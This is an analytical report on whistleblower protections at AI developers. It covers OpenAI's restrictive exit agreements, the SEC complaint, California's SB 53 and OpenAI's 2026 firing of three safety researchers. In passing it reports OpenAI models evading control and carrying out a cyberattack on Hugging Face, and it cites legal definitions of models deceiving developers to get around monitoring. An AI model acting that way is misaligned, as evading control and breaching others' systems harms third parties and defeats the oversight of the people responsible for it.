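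An employee who turned down OpenAI's release risked losing years of pay already earned, whereas one who turns down a severance agreement forgoes extra money, often a few weeks' or months' pay. Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses are common in the severance letters that law firms supply to start-ups, so Anthropic may have used a standard form. A standard form can still keep someone quiet about safety, and a company that says AI might be catastrophic has more reason than most to check what its forms forbid.

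McCandlish said at first that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A former employee who had left in 2022 replied that the agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He promised that the company would not enforce such agreements against people raising safety concerns, and it released this former employee from the entire agreement. Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual non-disparagement agreements.

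Anthropic had used secret agreements, but it is not clear how many. At least one person who left in 2023 reported that the company had never offered one. Anthropic disclosed the practice only after outsiders began asking about it, more than a month after the OpenAI story broke.

Some non-disparagement terms survive in 2026, including those in Google's older contracts. Much less is public about Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. If their agreements are as secret as OpenAI's were, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that they have no such terms. California's SB 53 now forbids large developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, but this ban does not extend to promises not to criticise the company in public.

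### Why a securities regulator can police employment contracts

By the end of June 2024, one or more current or former employees had filed a confidential complaint about OpenAI with the SEC. Their lawyer then wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. Senator Grassley's office obtained the letter, and it became public on 13 July. Kohn (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer, wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his clients wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that the agreements might have kept employees from disclosing.

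The letter is based on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains, the rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a person, or threatening to, would break the rule.

The SEC adopted the rule in 2011 to protect a whistleblower programme that Congress had created the year before in the Dodd-Frank Act. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. Companies could easily have undermined the programme by paying departing employees to promise that they would not talk to the SEC, or that they would hand back any award, so the agency had an obvious reason to police employment contracts.

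The rule applies to private companies because they sell securities too. A company that lies to a venture capital fund to raise money can commit securities fraud even if it never lists on a stock exchange. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) notes that the rules cover both companies on the New York Stock Exchange and privately held firms. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. OpenAI had raised billions from investors and was organising sales of its employees' equity.

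### The four alleged violations

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations that the letter alleged. For each, the letter cited companies that the SEC had already punished.

One allegation in the letter to the SEC was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the agency. A promise not to disparage the company to "any third party" covers regulators too, and an employee who believed that OpenAI had misled its investors could hardly report this without disparaging the company. The letter compared the clauses to agreements used by Brink's, a security company that paid $400,000 in 2022 over confidentiality terms with no exception for whistleblowers.

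The letter also alleged that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Under such a rule, the company would learn who was about to report it and could refuse. In the first case of this kind, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a form under which they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC acted on the form's wording alone, with no evidence that KBR had stopped anyone from contacting the agency. In 2021 Guggenheim Securities paid about $209,000 for telling staff to get approval before contacting a regulator.

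According to the letter, OpenAI also required people to keep the unlawful agreements secret. If a former employee cannot show the SEC a contract, the agency may never learn that the contract is illegal. The precedent involved customers rather than employees. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 for asking clients who received settlements to keep the agreements and the underlying facts confidential.

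The last allegation was that OpenAI made employees waive the whistleblower awards that Congress had created. A person who has waived an award can still file a report, but runs the same risk of being blacklisted with no prospect of money in return. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, paid $265,000 in 2016 over severance agreements with such a waiver, and the asset manager BlackRock paid $340,000 in 2017.

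These precedents make the legal theory look strong. KBR paid even though it had never enforced its form, so OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled equity would not be much of a defence. KBR also paid despite agreeing to change the form and contact people who had signed it. But the whistleblowers' exhibits are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which OpenAI agreements they submitted or whether another clause in them made an exception for regulators.

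The fines would not have troubled OpenAI much, since even $18 million is about 0.02% of the $80 billion at which investors valued it. The letter's other demands could have mattered more. It asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement and tell all past and current employees of their right to report violations. The contracts would have shown how many people had signed and what the versions had in common, which even hundreds of leaked pages could not show.

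### OpenAI's reply and Grassley's questions

OpenAI responded mainly by pointing to changes it had already made. The Washington Post (2024) quoted a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, as saying that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May, and that its whistleblower policy protected their right to go to any government agency. Her claim about the voided provisions is broader than the company's statement in May, which excluded mutual agreements. OpenAI also did not directly answer the allegations about prior consent or waived awards.

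Grassley wanted to see the documents. His staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again on 29 July, and had not received them by 1 August, when he wrote to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked three things, with answers due by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
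2. How many times since 2023 had employees asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it agreed?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had each one ended?

Grassley's best question was the one about permission. If OpenAI required consent, it might have records of people asking for it, and any refusal of a request would be strong evidence that the clause had kept something from the government. If nobody had asked, the clause could have been harmless or could have deterred everyone. Grassley could not force an answer, however, because he was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, and a senator in the minority cannot normally issue a subpoena alone.

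In a statement posted the same day, Altman said that OpenAI wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns. He said that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, which it had never used.

A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI about a remaining loophole. The company had told other senators that its employee handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. A company can usually change a handbook more easily than a signed contract, and the handbook may not cover former employees. The two lawmakers also asked for copies of the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July.

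It is unclear whether the SEC ever acted on the complaint. Neither the agency nor OpenAI immediately responded when a reporter asked about it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so the public might never find out if it reviewed the agreements and decided that OpenAI's changes were sufficient.

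### How much a securities rule can do for safety

An obvious objection to the complaint is that it relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which protects people who tell the SEC about possible securities violations. Most of the dangers raised in the June 2024 letter had nothing to do with securities, and the SEC is not equipped to judge whether a model is safe.

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o, the model it released in May 2024, into a week to meet the launch date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Suppose an employee on the testing team had wanted to report those concerns to the SEC.

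The rule would probably help if OpenAI had told investors that it tested every model thoroughly before release. The employee could then report that statement as possibly false, and no contract could lawfully prevent the report. But the statement would have to be important enough to affect an investor's decision, and the company could dispute what "thoroughly" means. Breaking the voluntary safety pledge that OpenAI made to the White House in 2023 would be securities fraud only if the pledge had also misled investors, which would be harder to show. If OpenAI had made no promise, the employee would have had no securities violation to report.

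The rule also does not protect an employee who talks to a journalist or an outside AI researcher. The other federal laws that the whistleblowers' lawyers cited do not protect those conversations either. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

Kohn replied that regulators cannot police AI at all without information from insiders, so the first step is to remove whatever stops insiders from coming forward. This argument has some merit, because employees who read that they may not disparage the company to anyone are unlikely to work out that the clause is void for one agency and one class of violation, and will probably keep quiet. And when the SEC made KBR change its form, the new wording allowed employees to report possible violations of federal law to any government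 agency, not only securities violations to the SEC.

But judging by the SEC's precedents, a successful complaint would have obtained little more than an exception for talking to regulators. The SEC did not require KBR to let employees criticise it in public. OpenAI had already gone further in May 2024, when a news story and the anger of its own staff led it to drop the non-disparagement clause entirely for most people. The leaked documents achieved more than a successful SEC complaint probably would have for an employee who wanted to call a lawful release reckless.

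The complaint may still be more useful as a model for later cases. Whistleblower Network News reports Kohn's advice that the safest way to report a safety concern at an AI company is an anonymous complaint to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives and has a similar programme. Public companies must regularly describe their risks to investors in detail, so as AI developers go public, they will make many more statements about safety that an employee could report as false.

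## Which disclosures California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 goes further than the SEC's rule because it protects some AI company staff who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press or the public.

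The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably qualified since.

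### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

1. Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
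3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An employee who tests whether models can help make biological weapons is clearly covered, but it is much less clear who else is. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a developer's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the people on the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

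SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, which favours the broad reading. But the Legislature deliberately replaced earlier wording that protected any employee, and a judge may hesitate to restore that protection. The word "responsible" also suggests that a person's assigned duties matter, rather than what they know. An intermediate reading that includes security and monitoring staff seems most likely, but an employee deciding whether to write to the attorney general can't count on it.

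### Which dangers and violations they may report

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

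SB 53 sets a threshold for the size of the possible harm but no minimum probability. A 1% chance that a model helps to kill 1,000 people could therefore qualify if a court considered that chance material, but a near-certainty that it will kill 40 people and injure nobody else could not, unless it also did enough damage to property. LawAI calls the threshold of 50 people unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It also objects that the harm must come from a single incident, because a model might kill hundreds of people separately over several months. SB 53 also excludes the risk that a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, however large, unless that risk fits another category.

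Many safety concerns fall well below SB 53's threshold of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated. Child safety is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so for her disclosure to be protected, she would have needed to point to a violation of some law.

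The Hugging Face break-in also fits the definition poorly. OpenAI's models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but a covered employee who warned of it would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) makes the harsher criticism that SB 53 mostly protects staff only after someone has died or been injured. This seems to be a misreading. The newspaper treats the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, but the Labor Code uses it to define which jobs make someone a covered employee. Covered employees may report a risk before anyone is hurt.

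Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a danger would cause. SB 53 requires only "reasonable cause to believe", not proof. But Rosenberg is right that employees must judge the scale of a disaster before they know whether the law protects them, and LawAI also expects this to deter people from reporting.

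Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53's other requirements. These include requirements that large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about it. In 2024, Jacob Hilton pointed out that an employee who saw OpenAI break its own testing commitments could tell only OpenAI. If such a commitment is in the published framework, the employee can now report the violation to the state. However, each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

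### Who may receive a report

SB 53 protects covered employees when they disclose information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the reported problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority". LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also describes the list of recipients as unclear. An employee who wants to brief a senator would be safer also writing to a federal agency or the attorney general, although the protection for that letter would not cover the conversation with the senator.

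The public will probably not see an employee's report. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that act to get them from the attorney general. The attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security. The office's annual summary of the reports must not compromise an employee's confidentiality. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring external reporting channels to be anonymous or confidential.

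### Contracts and notices

A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents them from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law.

OpenAI would probably violate SB 53 if it asked a covered employee to sign its old exit agreement today, because the promise not to disparage the company to "any third party" made no exception for the attorney general. But OpenAI could probably fix that by adding a sentence that allows protected reports, while keeping the ban on public criticism. Tech Policy Press similarly complains that SB 53 addresses restrictive agreements only where they prevent covered employees from making a disclosure.

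SB 53 does not mention former employees. A departing evaluator is still an employee when signing exit papers, so the ban on entering into a contract that prevents protected disclosures should apply. It is less clear whether someone who writes to the attorney general a year after leaving still counts as a covered employee.

SB 53 also does not specifically forbid a company to threaten departing employees' equity, as OpenAI had done. Cancelling someone's vested shares because they made a protected report would look like retaliation, although SB 53 does not define that word. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives firing, demotion, harassment and cuts in pay or hours as examples. Under Section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property. This plausibly means that a $1 billion fall in a company's market value does not count as a catastrophe,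 since the chapter refers to property damage only in its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reads it, less plausibly, as stopping a whistleblower from suing over a fall in the company's share price.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can do this by displaying a notice in every workplace, giving an equivalent one to new staff, and sending one periodically to people who work remotely. Or they can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they all acknowledge it. Either method is enough under the statute, and only covered employees must get notice, though a summary in the National Law Review presents both methods as compulsory and extends them to all employees.

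Whether a company posts a notice or sends individual ones could matter in a later dispute over whether an employee is covered. Unlike a posted notice, individual notices require the company to decide whom it considers covered. An employee who acknowledged one would have good evidence that the company had included them.

### The internal process and the records it creates

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable" process for covered employees to report the same dangers and violations anonymously. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share each report and its response with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom that report accuses.

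Suppose an evaluator reports on 3 March that managers cut short a test for weapons risks. By early June the company should have the report, three updates to the evaluator, and some record of what it shared with its directors. SB 53 does not require the company to publish any of this. But if the model later harms someone who sues, the plaintiff could demand these records in discovery, and an attorney general investigating a suspected violation could subpoena them earlier. The records would show when the directors learned of the problem and what the company told the evaluator it was doing about it, which would make it hard for the directors to claim they had not been told.

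The written record of reports and replies may be the most useful part of SB 53 for anyone who later has to reconstruct a developer's safety conduct. A dated report with the company's own replies is harder to dispute than an insider's memory of a warning. The evaluator might also have copies of the updates, which would make them harder for the company to lose.

A company could fairly easily avoid leaving a detailed record, though. It could write bland updates, or have its lawyers run the investigation and claim that their communications are privileged. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it sets no retention period for internal reports.

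Employees may also hesitate to use the process. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process, so the company's own legal team could run it. The law also does not explicitly bar the company from trying to identify who sent a report, which might be quick if only 20 people can use the channel and three of them saw the test.

LawAI also found that an employee can use the internal process on a good-faith belief, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a danger or violation. An evaluator who sincerely misreads an ambiguous test could use the process properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under that section if the company fires her.

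### What section 1102.5 adds

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees of any company in California who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for people who are not covered employees. A developer that breaks SB 53's publication and reporting duties violates state law, so its accountants and salespeople are also protected when they report it.

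| | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees of frontier developers | Any employee |
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | No |
| Violations | SB 53's own requirements | Any law, including SB 53 |
| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
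| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over the employee, or any employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| Press or public | No | No |

Section 1107.1 does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient of protected disclosures, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to it. An employee who tells that office that the company has hidden an incident would rely on section 1102.5 instead.

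### Five disclosures

Suppose a developer's test shows that its new model gives expert-level help with making a lethal virus. The company's published framework says it will not release such a model without a filter that blocks those answers, but managers decide to release it without one.

If the evaluator who ran the test writes to the attorney general, SB 53 almost certainly protects her. Assessing this kind of risk is her job, the law covers reports to the attorney general, and her results give her reasonable cause. She would probably be protected even if the framework did not mention filters, because the danger alone is enough. The company might still argue that the danger was not "specific and substantial", perhaps because the model's instructions would fail in a real laboratory. She would only have to prove that she had good reason to think they would work.

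A product engineer hears about the decision in a meeting and also writes to the attorney general. He builds the chat window and is probably not a covered employee, so his protection depends largely on what he writes. Neither section clearly protects him if he writes only that the release is dangerous, but if he writes that it breaks the company's published framework, he is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects him. He may not know this when he writes, so an employee in his position would benefit from talking to a lawyer first, or at least reading the framework.

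A lawsuit against xAI shows how lawyers can try to present a danger as a violation. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI fired in September 2025, alleges that he warned his managers that the company's chatbot, Grok, could help people make biological weapons and that it discriminated by race. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) relies on section 1102.5 and ties his warnings to a federal law against spreading instructions for weapons, to consumer protection law, and to a California provision on discrimination and safety in AI. The weapons law may not apply, because it generally requires knowing that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime. But Kim does not have to show that xAI broke any of these laws if he reasonably believed it had.

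A contractor who helped to run the virus test is in a weaker position because both sections protect only employees. This is a large gap, since developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. California law helps because, for most purposes under the Labor Code, it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows otherwise, though there are many exceptions. The argument is harder to make for someone employed by a separate testing firm. LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't protect the firms themselves if a developer stops hiring them because they made a report.

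If the evaluator posted her results on social media instead, SB 53 would not protect the post, and LawAI finds no explicit exception even for imminent danger. SB 53 would still protect a letter she had sent to the attorney general the day before, but the company could say that it fired her for the post.

Neither section protects an employee who takes the results to an outside evaluator, such as a nonprofit that tests models, unless the evaluator is part of a government body. A federal agency that tests models would probably count as a federal authority. An independent expert may be the best person to judge whether the results are alarming, but the employee cannot safely ask one without the company's permission. This matters in practice because work with outside researchers is part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026.

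The law is fairly settled for the evaluator who writes to the attorney general, the employee who posts in public and the employee who consults a private evaluator. The outcome for the engineer and the contractor depends largely on how courts interpret "covered employee" and "employee".

### How the Legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, an AI safety bill also by Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members.

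Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the California Legislature had added the whistleblower chapter by 27 February. In June an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. But between 2 and 5 September, shortly before the final votes, amendments dropped contractors, officers and board members and limited the chapter to employees whose responsibilities include critical safety incidents. Another amendment excluded risks from lawful federal activity, two months after the Defense Department announced partnerships with four AI developers.

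It is not publicly known who asked for these changes. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with his office. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text. He said that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protections unfairly against the companies, which also worried about their trade secrets. LawAI sees another advantage in the narrower text because the people responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed.

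The argument about informed reports has some merit. A salesperson who overhears that a model "failed the bio test" could easily misunderstand the result, and many such reports would waste the time of an office with little AI expertise. The argument about trade secrets is weaker. SB 53 protects only reports made to the authorities or to people inside the company, and it exempts those reports from public records requests, so letting more employees write to the attorney general would reveal little to competitors. The high threshold for catastrophic risk would also have filtered out many minor complaints without limiting which employees could report.

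Wiener called the protection for reports of lawful but unsafe conduct "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways have long protected employees and contractors who report hazards, and that a California health care law protects reports of unsafe conditions. SB 53 looks narrow beside those laws, but it filled a gap for AI, because section 1102.5 would not have protected the evaluator if the release were legal.

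In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch think the protections are inadequate as written but that the state could make up for much of this in how it interprets them. For example, the attorney general could publish guidance that security staff count as covered employees. Courts would not have to follow it, but employees would have a better idea of whether they are covered. Guidance would not raise the fines, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. That is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

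### Whether anyone has used it

No claim under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though someone may have filed one without attracting attention. Kim could not have relied on the section, because xAI fired him two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53.

Employees may have used the law privately. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an aggregated, anonymised yearly summary of covered employees' reports. Until then, the lack of public cases is very weak evidence that nobody has reported anything. Even the summary may show little more than how many reports the office reviewed.

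The best-known public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group. In February 2026, the group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its published safety report, but they need an insider to learn whether either document describes what the company actually did.

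The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to ask for a stronger law. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that the incident had fallen outside SB 53's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. If the Legislature adopted this proposal, whistleblower protection would also widen without any amendment to the Labor Code. Employees who saw the company neglect the monitoring could report a violation under section 1102.5, even if they did not expect the failure to cause 50 casualties.

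Governor Newsom signed more AI bills on 30 September 2026, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) highlights protections for workers. New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, so SB 53's original text most likely governs anything employees reported in 2026.

### Federal and European protection

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several gaps in California's law. Its danger standard has no 50-casualty threshold, and it would cover independent contractors. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* suggests that the 2024 controversy over OpenAI's contracts helped win some Republican interest in such protections. But by August 2026, Congress had passed neither the bill nor the similar amendment to the defence bill. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the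 amendment could become law then if negotiators keep it.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more kinds of people than SB 53 but requires a suspected breach of law. It has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it extends to family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, under the conditions that OpenAI's European policy describes.

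Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has run an online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and exchange messages with officials. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to report a developer that sells its model in Europe. But European protection against a dismissal in California would probably be hard to enforce, so the engineer would still depend mostly on sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 for job protection.

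## Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

An employee who loses a job after raising a safety concern still has to prove that the concern was a reason for the dismissal. Under both section 1107.1 and section 1102.5, a claim of retaliation has four elements:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer then harmed the employee's position, for example by a dismissal or a pay cut.
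4. The disclosure was a cause of that harm.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and members of Congress called them apparent whistleblowers. Nobody disputes the dismissals, but it is doubtful whether the researchers had made a protected disclosure.

### Who has to prove what

SB 53 divides the burden of proof between the two sides. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's decision, though not necessarily the main one. If the employee succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California applies the same two steps to claims under section 1102.5.

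Clear and convincing evidence has to make a fact highly probable. Courts don't attach a percentage to this, but suppose a jury takes it to mean 75%. An evaluator writes to the attorney general about a weapons test and emails files from it to a friend. Her company finds out about both and fires her. The jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the letter contributed to the decision, and a 60% chance that the company would have fired her over the files alone. She wins because she only had to pass 50% to show that the letter contributed, while the company had to reach 75% to show that it would have fired her anyway.

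This is generous to employees, but only to those who made a protected disclosure. If the evaluator had written to a newspaper instead of the attorney general, the company could admit that it fired her for doing so and still defeat a claim under either section.

### How OpenAI came to fire three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak studied why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour, helped with the same investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

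METR published its report on the break-in in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information published leaked details of a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes the events that followed. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI fired the three researchers.

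Koch, AIWI's founder, sees this as a company promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for sharing it. That may be fair, but a company can sincerely promise evaluators access and still want to decide what each of them gets.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations but did not disclose the specific reasons.

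The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak says the company told him orally that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him that it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered together on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its other oversight groups. They denied leaking anything to The Information and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on the break-in investigation while the company was still writing them. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked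 with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

By their account, Wang had permission to use the executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove her access, but IT did not, and the executive's messages stayed mixed in with hers. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

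OpenAI replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (statement reproduced in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

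Later that month, a more specific allegation emerged. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

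### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three at about the same time and gave their handling of information as the reason. Nobody seems to dispute that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about most of what a court would need to know.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, repeatedly, but it has not said what information | No |
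| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, OpenAI was still writing some of them |
| Did contact with METR play a part? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him so |
| Was safety the real issue? | No | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, but METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without non-public information, and Korbak was its technical contact. The researchers presumably mean that they gave outsiders nothing without permission. If so, the dispute may be less about what they shared than about who was entitled to approve it, and a judge would want to see the policies in force on the day of each conversation.

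The Signal chats could support either side. People who leak secrets have an obvious reason to use disappearing messages, but so do people who work on security and don't want old conversations stored on their phones. The researchers' letter did not mention Signal or Greenblatt. Perhaps OpenAI had not told them that the chats were the problem, or perhaps they preferred not to discuss the chats.

### Whether they made a protected disclosure

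METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so neither section protects what the researchers told them, even if it was a warning of a real danger.

Korbak's account therefore weakens his legal case, though it helps him publicly. If OpenAI fired him because of how he talked to METR, SB 53 does not prohibit the firing. He can fairly reply that talking to METR was his job. That makes the dismissal look unfair, but California employers can generally dismiss people unfairly as long as the reason is not illegal.

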